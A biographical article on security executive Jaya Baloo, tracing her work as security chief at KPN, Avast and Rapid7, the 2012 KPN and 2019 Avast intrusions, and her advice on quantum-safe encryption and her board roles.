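# Jaya Baloo: a career in telecom security, three security-chief posts and an AI security company

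## Education, telecom work and the rebuilding of security at KPN, to 2019

Jaya Baloo is a security executive who grew up in New York and has spent most of her career in the Netherlands. Since November 2026 she has been Chief Information Security Officer of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. She became known for her work at KPN, the largest Dutch telecom operator, where she ran security from 2012 to 2019.

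A Chief Information Security Officer, or CISO, is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's own systems and data. Engineers run the servers and product teams decide what to launch, while the CISO writes the security rules they have to follow, sends testers to attack the systems, and leads the response when someone breaks in. Much of this work concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use. Fixing a vulnerability is harder than finding one, because someone in another department has to do it, usually by installing a patch from the software's maker. That person may have a deadline and little interest in security, so the CISO needs the authority to insist.

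### From BASIC to telecom networks

Most public information about Baloo's early years comes from Baloo herself, chiefly from an interview around 2022 on the Modern CTO Podcast, *Defending the Antivirus Authority with Jaya Baloo, CISO at Avast*. A public school teacher arranged classes in BASIC, a beginners' programming language, when she was about nine, and she got a computer that Christmas. Later she wrote a BASIC program that dialled numbers in her area, where calls were free, and listened for bulletin board systems, computers that hobbyists ran for others to phone into. According to Intelligent CISO's *Inspiring the new generation of CISOs*, a magazine profile from her KPN years, the difference between a programming mistake and deliberate malice drew her in.

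She attended Tufts University, near Boston, reportedly from 1991 to 1995. On the podcast she said she studied "something completely different" from computing while fixing printers and looking after VAX minicomputers for the computer science department. She didn't name the subject, and her conference biographies leave it out too. She also had a side job at Cybersmith, a Harvard Square venue with virtual reality games, where she taught customers to use the internet with FTP, Gopher and other tools for finding and fetching files. She counts these student jobs as her first major ones because she learned the most from them.

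After university she worked for a bank, where her job reportedly involved export limits on cryptography. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, so a bank with offices abroad could not simply install the same software everywhere. She then worked in telecom, at KPN's consultancy arm, France Telecom and Verizon.

Biographies differ on what she did at France Telecom. The Org, a website of company organisation charts, lists her as a Technical Security Specialist. HITB GSEC's *Jaya Baloo Chief Information Security Officer, KPN*, a 2015 conference profile, gives no job title for those years but describes projects in lawful interception, network traffic inspection, security for internet and mobile telephony, and national network design. The projects are more informative than the title because they show that she designed networks for a living and came to security from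 that work.

### How lawful interception works

In lawful interception, a telecom provider taps communications under a warrant, as the law requires. Baloo was practice lead for lawful interception at Verizon in the Netherlands, but she worked in a consultancy unit and mostly designed secure networks. She had already helped build interception systems in earlier jobs. She discussed what can go wrong with interception on the Modern CTO Podcast.

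The operator starts with the warrant, which determines what it may collect. It then has to copy the target's traffic without disturbing the network for other users, which means keeping the tap away from the equipment that carries the live service.

The copying must also stay hidden. Network engineers often watch graphs of the traffic through each router. If the operator starts copying everything on a small network, the load jumps, and a target who can see detailed enough graphs can tell from the change that somebody is listening.

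The operator's own staff can also misuse the tapping system. Baloo's example is an employee who wants to tap an ex-girlfriend or ex-boyfriend. The safeguard is a strong audit log, a record of every use of the system that someone else can check, because without one nobody can tell a legitimate tap from a private one.

Her last worry is about attackers. Network equipment often comes with tapping modules built in, and she called the trouble these can cause "a whole other level of pain". An operator that wants to offer a public service has to own a machine for secretly copying its customers' communications. If an intruder takes over that machine, the measures that hide the tap also hide the intruder.

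### The 2012 break-in at KPN

KPN grew out of the Dutch state telephone company, and according to Baloo, airports, offshore oil rigs and the emergency services depend on its network. In early 2012 a teenager gained deep access to the network.

*Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* (2013), the decision in which the Dutch consumer and markets regulator (ACM) fined KPN, shows that there had been warnings for months before the company was hacked. In June 2011 a software maker and several security organisations published a vulnerability that let an outsider take full control of a machine. KPN ran the affected program on many of its servers. In December the accountancy firm KPMG told KPN that it was using the vulnerable version, and KPN was still using it on 15 January 2012. The company objected that the available patch did not fully fix the flaw, which may be true, but it only analysed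 and tested the patch after the hack. KPN also had no formally appointed CISO for about five months before the break-in. Its compliance office stood in, and nobody updated the security policy.

Two ministers gave parliament a timeline of the break-in in a letter printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2012). The first traces of the intruder date from 16 January. KPN received a tip on 18 January, confirmed the break-in on 20 January and closed the entrance he had used. It then discovered that he had also given himself access to other systems, and on 27 January it asked the National Cyber Security Centre for help. By 3 February KPN had reinstalled and isolated the systems that held customer information.

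He had access rights on the servers that translate internet names into addresses, and user rights on one router. For a time, he could therefore have influenced the routing of KPN's consumer customers' traffic, including emergency calls made over the internet. KPN found no evidence that he had redirected traffic or copied customer information.

Baloo described the attack in a 2018 interview, Cyber Security Dispatch's *From One CISO to Another, Get Back to the Basics*. She said the hacker found one unpatched vulnerability on the outer edge of the network and moved from machine to machine until he controlled about 300 systems. She gave his age as 15, but the Dutch trade press and the South Korean police both gave it as 17.

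Police arrested him in March 2012 in Barendrecht, near Rotterdam. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, he had boasted about KPN in a chat with students at a South Korean science institute. *Multinational swoop nets two hackers* (2012), a news report, adds that a student at the institute reported the case, four Dutch investigators visited Seoul in February, and police in Australia arrested a second teenager. Security Management later reported that the Dutch boy got 100 hours of community service.

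### Two million e-mail accounts

On Friday 10 February 2012, KPN shut down e-mail for about two million customers. Accounts of the reason conflict. Mark Hofman of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote the next day that a public list of customer details confirmed the theft of data from KPN (Hofman (2012), in *KPN (Dutch Telecommunications company) Hack*), but a reader corrected him in the comments. The Hacker News (2012) blamed the shutdown on the January hack, then reported that the arrest of the 17-year-old had nothing to do with that hack. KPN's statement on the arrest links it to the hack.

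Somebody had published a list of supposed KPN customers, and KPN could not rule out that the data had leaked from its own systems. The ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the details came not from KPN's systems but from a website where customers had left their KPN e-mail addresses, and KPN reached the same conclusion, as Computable (2012) reported. The website belonged to Baby-Dump, a shop for baby goods. In a later Computable article, a Dutch hacker explained that someone had probably assembled the list by merging stolen data from at least two databases and filtering for "kpn.nl", which produced 539 addresses. Fewer than 15% of them were still correct.

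So the published list had nothing to do with the January intruder. The intrusion did contribute indirectly to the e-mail shutdown, because KPN had just spent three weeks chasing someone through its servers and shut down e-mail as a precaution when it saw a list with its name on it. ACM counts the shutdown among KPN's measures after the hack, which is fair, but that doesn't mean the hacker stole two million people's mail.

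### The fine

OPTA, then the telecom regulator, opened an investigation in February 2012. ACM took it over in 2013 and fined KPN 364,000 euros that December. The basic fine was 280,000 euros, for failing in the legal duty to protect customers' personal data. ACM added 30% because KPN had kept quiet about an internal investigation, and upheld this point in its decision on KPN's objection, *Beslissing op bezwaar van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* (2014). KPN had told the regulator on 14 March 2012 that it foresaw no further reports on the hack, but the internal report is dated 15 March.

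The fine covers the period from September 2010 to 15 January 2012, so it stops the day before the break-in. ACM was penalising the state of KPN's defences, and it found plenty:

- KPN had no central policy for installing patches, and the department that looked for vulnerabilities did not coordinate with the departments that had to fix them.
- It could not say which security zone 146 of its systems were in.
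- The part of the network that the hacker reached had no system for detecting intrusions, and KPN kept no central log of events there.
- A simple penetration test, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weak points, would have turned up the vulnerable software.

KPN fought this for three years. It argued that it fended off more than 26,000 attempted break-ins a day and that one had succeeded, that nobody had taken any personal data, and that ACM was demanding a disproportionately expensive level of security. It also argued that, as a large old company of mostly autonomous units, it left security to the lower levels because policy from the top had little effect. This last argument comes close to describing the problem. ACM replied that the law requires appropriate protection beforehand, whether or not anyone breaks in, and that responding well afterwards does not make up for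 poor prevention.

The appeal court agreed with ACM in 2016. Computable (2016) reported the court's view that the hacker could easily have reached customers' addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers, even though he didn't. KPN accepted the ruling. It had already paid the fine, and a spokesman said the company had mainly wanted clearer reasons for it.

The 26,000 figure deserves some scepticism, because most attempted break-ins on the internet are automated and crude, and blocking thousands of them shows little about how well a network would withstand one patient person. According to ACM, this intruder needed no advanced knowledge or tools to exploit the flaw.

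### What Baloo built

In March 2012 KPN announced that it would soon appoint a chief cybersecurity officer with a supporting unit, and set up a central control room to monitor its systems around the clock. Baloo became CISO that year, so the failings behind the fine predate her, as does some of the praise. ACM found that KPN had met its duty of care after the hack, but it only examined the weeks up to 15 March 2012, before the new security chief was appointed. The credit for that finding belongs to the people who did the emergency repairs, and it isn't evidence about the seven years that followed.

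It seems safer to say that Baloo rebuilt security at KPN than that she started from nothing. The Org says she "established" the security team, and she said on the podcast that she had to build something up from scratch. But according to the regulator's papers, KPN had a CISO post before her, even if it was empty. It also had a written security policy, a department that scanned for vulnerabilities, and an emergency response team, KPN-CERT, which OPTA mentioned in its demand for documents in February 2012. It lacked anyone who could make these work together.

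Her clearest change was to take decisions about risk away from the business units. In many companies, a manager who doesn't want to fix a vulnerability can sign a form accepting the risk. Baloo called this practice evil in her interview with Cyber Security Dispatch. She said a manager with a budget of 8 million should not accept a risk of 25 million, and usually can't quantify it anyway. At KPN, only her team could decide how to reduce a risk or whether to accept it. If the team saw no way to reduce it, the question went to the board of management. KPN had defended nearly the opposite arrangement before the regulator, with each department making its own choices.

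A new product at KPN had to go through a penetration test, and the findings could stop it from going live. Baloo admitted that marketing departments would rather skip the test, and that they hate the security team when a bad result arrives the week before a launch. Her remedy was to schedule the test and time for repairs from the start. She did not say how often a test delayed a product at KPN.

Baloo tracked how long vulnerabilities and incidents stayed open. Microsoft releases patches on a fixed Tuesday each month, and one company may install them within 24 hours while another takes 20 weeks. Until a patch is installed, an attacker can read about the flaw and use it. The flaw that let the hacker into KPN had been public for seven months. She applied the same reasoning to incidents, because a company doesn't fully know what is still wrong while one stays open. She did not say how long KPN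 took to fix vulnerabilities or close incidents, either before or during her tenure.

Baloo also had a theory about why companies let their security slip again, which she called the security rollercoaster. After a break-in, the security team gets all the money and attention it wants. Then the board finds the work tedious and loses interest, and the budget shrinks until the next break-in. She tracked repair times to break this cycle, because they give a board something to look at in a quiet year.

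The best-documented part of the programme is the material Baloo made public. KPN put its security policies on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, together with a small tool that helps security staff and business managers discuss how large a risk is. Baloo described the tool as simple and "kind of dumb". It collected no information from its users, and in 2018 a new version was going through a penetration test. Publication let outsiders read KPN's rules and criticise or copy them, but it doesn't show that KPN's departments followed them. Before 2012, part of the trouble had been that staff did not know the policy or had problems applying it.

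Much less is public about the team. The control room that KPN promised in 2012 had become a project by September 2013, when KPN told ACM that it was improving the monitoring of its IT data centres and setting up a security operations centre. Baloo did not describe the team's size or divisions in the 2018 interview, and the speaker biographies mention only "an amazing information security team of highly driven specialists".

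Those biographies generally need careful handling, because conference organisers evidently reuse the same paragraph and a claim that appears in five biographies may have only one source. The Swiss Cyber Storm conference credited her with 18 years in information security in 2019, and the World Economic Forum's *Jaya Baloo*, a page still online in 2026, gives the same figure. The same caution applies to The Org's claim that the world recognises her team's practices as leading. The awards she won at KPN show that people in the industry thought well of her, but they are weak evidence about the network's security.

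KPN also worked with its competitors through the Dutch Continuity Board, where rival Dutch providers shared live data on attacks that flood a network with traffic until it can't serve its customers. Each provider sees only the part of an attack that reaches its own network. If it tells the others what the traffic looks like and where it is coming from, they can start filtering before the attack reaches them. Telecom companies have little to lose by cooperating on this, since their networks connect to one another and an attacker who hits one may well hit another next.

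Six years into the job, Baloo told the trade magazine Via Satellite that "telcos worldwide are actually not prepared" (*KPN CISO Examines the Cyber Threat*, 2018). She spoke of the whole industry as "we" and compared security people to firemen who run from one fire to the next. She left KPN in September 2019 and started at the antivirus company Avast on 1 October.

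## Avast and Rapid7, including the 2019 intrusion at Avast

Baloo's rule is to stay in a job for at least two years and not much longer than seven. By 2019 she had spent seven years at KPN, and she told the Modern CTO Podcast that she could do the job well and needed something else. She was already looking when someone approached her about Avast, a Czech company whose free antivirus program she used to recommend to people who couldn't afford a business product. Avast (2019) announced her appointment as CISO on 12 July.

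"I thought this job was going to be a piece of cake," Baloo told the technology writer David Strom, who summarised their interview in his blog post *CISO faces breach on first day on the job*. Her main worry was boredom. She wrongly assumed that people who sell security would agree at once if she wanted to limit somebody's access to a system. Avast had "silos and tribes and different loyalties just like everyone else". Its engineers were good, so they asked for a lot of network privileges, and they got them because everyone knew they could handle them.

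When a bad penetration test delays a product, as it could at KPN, Baloo tells her colleagues so plainly and asks what they have to do that is more important. Interviewers often ask CISOs how they win over other executives, and most say they present security as something that helps the business. Baloo doesn't. "I don't lie about that stuff," she said on the Modern CTO Podcast. Her approach probably works better at a security company, where her question is hard to answer, than at a company that sells something else.

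### Code-signing keys and the CCleaner precedent

An antivirus program has deep access to the computer it protects and updates itself constantly, so anyone who could send out a false update would control many computers at once. To prevent this, a software maker proves that an update is its own by signing it with a secret code-signing key. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses the key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The user's computer checks the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate confirms that the public key belongs to the maker. If anyone changes the file after signing, the check fails.

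A thief with the secret key can sign any file, and the check will pass. They still need a way to deliver the file, so the worst case is an intruder who has both the key and access to the maker's update system. The first victims would be the users who install every update promptly. Baloo made this point to SiliconANGLE in 2023, saying that such attacks "threaten our best customers".

Avast had already dealt with a similar intrusion. In July 2017 it bought Piriform, the maker of CCleaner, a popular program for clearing junk files off Windows computers. According to Avast's *Clarifying what happened and outlining our next steps in protecting CCleaner customers* (2017), intruders had probably broken into Piriform before the sale, perhaps by 3 July. They altered CCleaner during the build process, the step that turns source code into a finished program. Intruders who can do this don't need to steal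 the maker's signing key, because the maker signs and ships their code. Piriform released the altered version on 15 August, no security company noticed for four weeks, and 2.27 million people used it.

The attackers wanted only a few of those people. Their code contacted a server, which sent a second malicious program to selected computers at certain technology and telecom companies. After recovering the server's database, Avast reported in *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) that 1,646,536 computers had contacted the server and 40 had received the second program. Avast had earlier told customers it believed the second program never activated. That was too optimistic, which is a reason to read its confident statements of 2019 with some care.

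### The Abiss intrusion, May to October 2019

Avast (2019) described the new intrusion, which it named Abiss, in a blog post that Baloo wrote with the communications team. The earliest suspicious activity dates from 2 a.m. on 14 May 2019. The attacker had stolen staff usernames and passwords and used them on Avast's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection through which employees reach the internal network from outside. Someone had forgotten to switch off a temporary VPN profile that didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Krebs on Security (2019) commented that a second proof would have stopped almost all break-ins through such forgotten accounts.

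More activity followed on 15 May, 24 July and 11 September. The stolen account had no special rights, but the attacker obtained those of a domain administrator, who controls the accounts and machines on a Windows network. They also copied the network's directory of users, a step towards getting more passwords. A Microsoft monitoring tool flagged the copying, but Avast's staff dismissed the alert as a false alarm.

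On 23 September Avast noticed suspicious behaviour on its network and began to investigate. Baloo was travelling and had not yet left her old job when her future colleagues phoned to say that they wanted to call in an outside forensics firm. She thought they were overreacting and told them to call nobody until she understood what they were dealing with. After a long talk she agreed that they needed the firm. This story is public only because Baloo tells it. The Czech counterintelligence service (BIS) and the Czech police also joined the investigation.

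On 25 September Avast stopped all upcoming releases of CCleaner and began checking the old ones. This was probably the most important protective step in the affair, and it came six days before Baloo started. She may have had a say by phone, but much of the credit must go to people already at Avast.

Baloo started on 1 October, and that day the investigators looked again at the dismissed alert and realized what it meant. Some logs were incomplete or misleading, and somebody had accidentally deleted evidence. She told Strom that she didn't know which of her new colleagues had the right information and which were just good talkers. On 4 October, just before noon, the attacker came back through the same VPN profile, which Avast had deliberately left open.

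On 15 October Avast sent CCleaner users a clean version with a new signature, then revoked the old certificate. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Avast security advisory* (2019) gives the same order of events. Revoking a certificate tells computers to stop trusting it, which would make a secretly copied key much less useful. Sending the new version first gave users a copy their computers would still trust. Avast also reset the login details of all its staff.

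Avast then warned other security companies that might face the same kind of attack, so that they could fix their weak points before the news came out. Baloo has not named the companies or said when Avast warned them. Avast published its post about the intrusion on 21 October. That day Baloo told Dark Reading (*Avast foils another CCleaner attack*, 2019) that her team had looked for stolen signing keys and malicious updates, going back through six months of releases, and found neither.

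A month later, in Security Boulevard's *Q&A With New Avast CISO Jaya Baloo* (2019), she said a company should own up and tell customers what they need to know, but hold back the full story until it has checked the facts. Avast took four weeks to publish its account of Abiss, and included the embarrassing parts, such as the forgotten profile and the dismissed alert.

### Was it right to keep watching?

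Baloo called leaving an attacker inside "not standard" and "a pretty crazy step initially", but she still thinks it was right. She argues that a company that shuts everything off at once never learns how far the attacker got, and may close one entrance while leaving another open.

Avast published little evidence of what it learned this way. Of the seven suspicious events it listed, only the one on 4 October happened after the investigation began. Avast found the other six, and discovered that the attacker had several stolen accounts, from logs it would have had anyway. Baloo says the team observed the attacker moving through the network, so it may well have learned more than it published.

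The risk was considerable, because a domain administrator can create new accounts, wipe traces or try to reach the machines that build the software. Baloo says the decision depends on how much of its own network a company can see. She says every network she has come to had gaps, and that Avast's was probably no different. Avast's logs were incomplete and it had missed an alert, so it was a doubtful place to take that risk.

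The halt on releases makes the decision defensible. While Avast was shipping no new versions of CCleaner, the most likely target, the attacker could not insert malicious code into one, so CCleaner's users were fairly safe. Avast's internal data had less protection. Baloo mentioned "another bit of collateral damage" that the company could repair, without saying what it was. She also said Avast had no evidence of harm to any customer at the time.

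Dave Aitel, a security researcher, was less impressed. In *Avast!* (Aitel, 2019), a message to his mailing list, he mocked the "spin" in Avast's headline, which said that the company "fights off" an espionage attempt. The criticism is reasonable, since the attacker had held administrator's rights. He also doubted that CCleaner was the real target. He wrote that he would break into an antivirus company to watch how it tracks government hackers. If that was the aim, the attacker might have succeeded without tampering with an update. But Aitel offered no evidence about this intruder, and both Avast and BIS believed that CCleaner was the target.

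Avast did not say who was responsible, or whether it was the same group as in 2017. BIS said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Avast target of cyber-security attack, firm and Czech counterintelligence say* that everything in the data so far suggested the attack came from China. The statement, as Reuters reported it, included no technical evidence that outsiders could check. In 2022 Baloo said the agencies she had worked with were "fairly confident" that the attack came from China, but repeated that Avast doesn't do attribution. Avast had good reason to be careful, because in the 2017 case it had found clues pointing to China and warned that they were all easy to forge. The attackers' working hours in that case also suggested a time zone further west.

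Baloo's two lessons for Avast were that it had to make better use of the data it was already collecting and that its engineers had to accept "a few more hoops" before reaching the most valuable systems. She also began a complete overhaul of the network. In 2022 she said the aim was to make every attack harder and more expensive, since no company can prevent them all. She gave no figures for Avast's progress.

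### Jumpshot

In January 2020, PCMag and Motherboard revealed that Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot was selling data on the websites that Avast's users visited. Avast said it had removed personal details, but the reporters found it easy to connect browsing histories with particular people, according to Fortune's *Free antivirus software Avast selling user browsing histories* (2020). On 30 January, Avast (2020) announced that it was closing Jumpshot. Avast's chief executive, Ondrej Vlcek, apologised and said he felt personally responsible. The Czech data protection office opened an investigation in February.

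In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Avast to pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling browsing data for advertising. The FTC alleged that Avast had promised to protect people from online tracking while selling their detailed browsing data to more than 100 other parties. It said one contract, with the advertising group Omnicom, covered every click by half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries.

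Baloo had been at Avast for less than four months when it closed Jumpshot, and no available source describes her as involved in the sale of the data or the closure. It is also unclear whether she knew about the business when she joined. She had said that she loved Avast's mission of treating cybersecurity as a fundamental right, including for people who can't pay for it, but Jumpshot sold data collected from users of Avast's free products.

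### Rapid7

Baloo next joined Rapid7, an American company that sells software and services for finding vulnerabilities and detecting intruders. It announced her as Chief Security Officer (CSO) on 20 March 2023. A CSO's job is similar to a CISO's but sometimes broader, as hers was. According to the announcement (Mitchell 2023, *Rapid7 appoints Jaya Baloo as Chief Security Officer*), she would run the company's internal security programme, sit on the executive team, and work with customers and the wider security community. She said that she wanted to strengthen the internal programme and help customers defend themselves.

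That July she told IT Brew, in *Rapid7’s new CSO Jaya Baloo on her cybersecurity philosophy* (2023), that "compliance is the floor and security is the ceiling". She had been harsher about compliance in her interview with Strom, where she complained about reports that reassure the board while nobody checks the firewall rules. She noted that some of the companies that suffered the biggest attacks were following the regulations at the time.

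Her job at Rapid7 included using the company's own products before customers did, and she called herself "customer zero" in *Titans of Tech* (Raynel, 2023). Rapid7's security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks, served both its customers and the company itself. SiliconANGLE's *Rapid7’s security chief Jaya Baloo* (2023) gives the example of the wave of attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Rapid7's threat intelligence staff saw the attacks as they happened and could prepare a quick response. This is to the staff's credit, but she had been there only a few months, so it is little evidence of what she changed.

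The interview came around the time Rapid7 announced, on 8 August 2023, that it would lay off more than 400 people, 18% of its staff. SiliconANGLE did not report whether Baloo's team lost anyone. She described the break-ins at KPN and Avast as career highlights because they forced separate teams to work together, and said the leaders of both companies "took it well and upped their security game". According to the article, she was at KPN three months before the 2012 hack, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's finding that the CISO's post was vacant at the time.

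There are no published measurements of her work at Rapid7, such as repair times or outside test results. The company's annual report for 2024, excerpted in Board Cybersecurity's *Rapid7, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025), describes a CSO who directs the security programme and helps keep the board's audit committee informed, but the excerpt doesn't name the CSO.

No available source gives the date she left either. She was still CSO in October 2023. Her only listed post on Rapid7's blog, about how the CISO's job would change in 2024, links to an article dated 12 January 2024, so she was probably there at least until then. Later profiles list her as chief operating officer of a "Stealth Startup", a company not yet publicly announced. The RSA Conference speaker page with that title is undated, and the World Economic Forum profile gives the same title above text that still describes her as Rapid7's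 CSO.

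## Quantum security advice, board seats and honours

Organisations most often ask Baloo for advice on what quantum computers will do to encryption. Her interest came from lawful interception. In 2019 she recalled in TU Delft's magazine *Quantum Internet* that more than ten years earlier she had discussed with others how anyone could tap a line protected by quantum physics. By 2019 she was KPN's "Quantum Ambassador" as well as its CISO.

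### Why a quantum computer threatens encryption

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over the internet. Each publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. A calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse links the two keys. In RSA, a widely used method, the owner multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. The multiplication takes a fraction of a second, but no ordinary computer can recover the primes from the result in any useful time.

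A large quantum computer could find the secret prime numbers that RSA encryption relies on. Its qubits can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, and Shor's algorithm uses them to find a repeating pattern that reveals the primes. The same algorithm breaks the other public-key systems in common use. Baloo's 2016 KPN slides, *Everything is Quantum*, list it next to Grover's algorithm, a faster way of searching. Grover's algorithm weakens symmetric encryption, where both sides hold the same secret key, but it is a milder threat because doubling the key length makes up for it.

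An eavesdropper can record and store encrypted traffic now, then read it once a quantum computer can decrypt it. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* calls this "store-now-decrypt-later" and treats it as a present threat. On the Modern CTO Podcast, Baloo asked "in time for what?" after the host mentioned a guest who expected better algorithms to be ready when people needed them.

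Some invented numbers illustrate her point. Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for ten years, replacing its encryption will take five years, and a capable quantum computer is twelve years away. Data it sends today is safe because it only needs to stay secret until year ten. But data it sends with the old encryption at the end of year five must stay secret until year fifteen, and an eavesdropper who recorded it could read it in year twelve. Anything sent with the old encryption after year two has the same problem. To avoid it, the organisation would have to finish replacing its encryption within two years, or have started three years ago.

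In practice, nobody knows the twelve. In her 2016 slides, Baloo relayed an expectation that within a year Google would run a "quantum supremacy" experiment, in which a quantum computer beats ordinary ones at some task. Google announced one in 2019.

### Her advice

Baloo has recommended much the same plan since 2016.

Baloo's advice starts with a list of the cryptography an organisation uses and what each method is for. Internet connections, VPNs and banking systems use different methods, and a company can't replace one it doesn't know it has. The list is probably the most useful part of her advice. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the research institutes CWI and TNO give similar guidance in a handbook whose second edition came out in December 2024. According to ERCIM News' *AIVD, CWI and TNO published renewed handbook for quantum-safe cryptography*, the new edition has more concrete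 advice on finding cryptography and preparing to switch methods.

Next, Baloo advises the organisation to use the longest keys its current methods allow. She calls this buying time, and on the podcast she recommended it for "every bit of cryptography" in use. Longer keys work well for symmetric encryption but do much less for RSA, because Shor's algorithm can factor longer numbers fairly easily. An attacker would need a somewhat bigger quantum computer, which may delay the attack by a few years.

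Her third step is quantum key distribution on a few important links, such as the one between a main data centre and its backup. The sender transmits faint pulses of light, ideally single particles, each prepared in one of several quantum states. An eavesdropper cannot copy the particles, and measuring them disturbs some. The sender and receiver compare a sample of their results and discard the key if they find too many errors. Otherwise they use it to encrypt their data in the ordinary way. Baloo's remark in *Quantum Internet* that the data is "encrypted at the physical layer" is a little imprecise, because only the key exchange is quantum. She acknowledged that the technique does not scale well over long distances or large networks.

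She expects post-quantum cryptography to provide most of the protection against quantum computers. These methods run on ordinary computers and use mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. Software updates can bring them to phones and web shops, which will never have their own optical link. She cited McEliece, from 1978, as a method that already existed, and said the difficulty was making such algorithms efficient enough for a smartphone. The main obstacle with McEliece is that its public keys are hundreds of thousands of bytes long.

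Finally, the organisation should be able to switch encryption methods again. Baloo calls this crypto agility, and tells people to assume that "stuff is going to break", usually because somebody implements a good method badly. Sometimes the method itself is flawed, as with SIDH, a post-quantum method that she included in her 2016 slides with a quotation from the cryptographer Phil Zimmermann calling it "the hottest thing we have". In 2022 two researchers broke it in about an hour with an ordinary computer. A company that had built SIDH into its products in a way that made it hard to replace would have had to start again.

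### What KPN tried

Under Baloo, KPN set up quantum key distribution between its data centres in The Hague and Rotterdam, using equipment from the Swiss company ID Quantique. KPN (2016) announced the link on the day of a European quantum conference and promised customers "unmatched security". The company did not publish how fast the link produced keys, how often it failed or whether any customer's data went over it. Three years later Baloo said companies were not yet offering quantum key distribution as a managed service, so the link is better described as a trial than a product.

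In June 2019 KPN agreed to provide infrastructure and locations for research by QuTech, a quantum institute of Delft University of Technology and the research organisation TNO. According to QuTech (2019), the aim was a first network connecting several Dutch cities through entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measurements agree in ways classical physics can't explain. Such a network is more ambitious than key distribution, and over long distances it needs devices called quantum repeaters to extend the link. Baloo said people would be lucky to see a commercial quantum internet in five to ten years.

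She left KPN that September, and others produced the next result. QuTech's *Untappable quantum cryptography becomes practical with MDI-QKD* (2021) describes a form of key distribution that ran on KPN fibre alongside normal internet traffic, with help from Cisco. The engineers said its cost scaled to many users. This addresses part of Baloo's objection about scale, because an operator that can share a fibre doesn't have to reserve one for quantum signals.

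### Physicists against cryptographers

On the podcast Baloo described a "continuous disagreement between physicists and cryptographers", with the people who run networks caught in the middle.

The physicists object that nobody has proved post-quantum cryptography secure. As Baloo put it, the algorithms don't always pass the "NP hardness test". A problem is NP-hard if a fast way of solving it would also solve a huge range of other difficult problems. Even passing this test would not prove an algorithm secure, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in the cases that a real system produces, and nobody has proved that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The physicists are right that the case for security rests on many clever people having tried and failed to break the algorithms, and one of them, SIDH, was eventually broken.

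The security proofs for quantum key distribution assume that the equipment behaves as the theory says. Real lasers and detectors have flaws, and Baloo's own slides had an item on attacks on such equipment. The two ends also have to confirm that they are talking to each other and not to an intruder in between. For this they need either a secret they already share or a digital signature, which relies on the mathematics that the physicists distrust.

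Baloo would use each technique where it fits and start now, which seems sensible for a telecom company that owns its fibre. The cryptographers have the better case for most other organisations, which can install software everywhere, including where they cannot lay quantum links. In 2019 she said there "should really be no reason" not to use quantum key distribution in a few places, but the price of the special hardware needed at both ends is a reason not to.

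Official advice has moved towards the cryptographers' position. The American standards institute NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre prefers post-quantum cryptography, according to Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026). The remaining work in 2026 is mostly migration, although *Towards Quantum-Safe Networking* (2025), a white paper from Europe's research network GÉANT, still includes both post-quantum cryptography and quantum key distribution in the transition.

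### Past advisory and board roles

Baloo served on the supervisory board of NOS, the Dutch public broadcaster for news and sport. NOS (2022) lists her in May 2022 and NOS (2023) in November 2023. *Dr. Jaya Baloo*, a 2026 biography from ISC2, an association of security professionals, calls her a former member. The register NOS publishes of its people's outside work is the best evidence for several of her posts.

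Both editions also list her on the advisory board of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and on the IT committee of the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays Dutch state pensions. The 2026 biographies mention neither role, so both have probably ended. The register marked her seat at the cyber security centre as paid in 2022 and unpaid in 2023, so either the terms changed or an entry is wrong.

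Baloo's main quantum post was at the EU Quantum Flagship, a research programme with a budget of about a billion euros. She sat on an EU steering committee for it in 2016 and 2017, according to the University of Twente's *Honorary doctorates UT for IPCC-cochair, cybersecurity expert, science visionary and entrepreneurial Prince* (2021). A Flagship brochure printed after she joined Avast lists her as vice-chair of its Strategic Advisory Board. This board meets every quarter, steers the programme's strategic agendas and designed the measures of its progress, according to the Flagship's *Strategic Advisory Board (SAB)* page. She was still a member in November 2023, and ISC2 now calls her a former vice chair.

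Shareholders of Nixu, a Finnish cybersecurity company, elected Baloo to its board on 7 April 2020 (Help Net Security, *Jaya Baloo elected to Nixu’s Board of Directors*, 2020) and re-elected her in March 2021 (Nixu, 2021). The NOS register still listed her as a board member in May 2022 but no longer did in November 2023.

Biographies from ISC2 and the European standards body ETSI are the only sources for two of Baloo's roles. Both say that she was an expert on quantum technology and cybersecurity for the World Economic Forum and advised Europol's European Cybercrime Centre. Neither gives dates or describes the advice, so "advised" could mean one meeting or several years of work. The World Economic Forum's own profile of her doesn't mention the expert role.

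### Current roles

Her best-documented board seat is at Yubico, a Swedish company that makes small hardware keys for secure login. Shareholders first elected her on 14 May 2024 (Yubico, 2024) and most recently re-elected her on 5 May 2026 (Yubico, 2026). The fee is 575,000 Swedish kronor a year. Yubico's *Corporate Governance Report* (2026) classes her as independent of both the company and its major shareholders, which was true of only two of the seven directors in 2025. It records her attendance as nine meetings out of nine, but elsewhere lists fourteen board meetings that year.

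Security companies share information about attacks through the Cyber Threat Alliance. Its *Board of Directors* page lists Baloo, but still with her title at AISLE, the start-up she co-founded. Apart from the alliance's president, the other directors are all listed with posts at technology companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. If her seat is also tied to her employer, she may lose it because of her move to Cohere.

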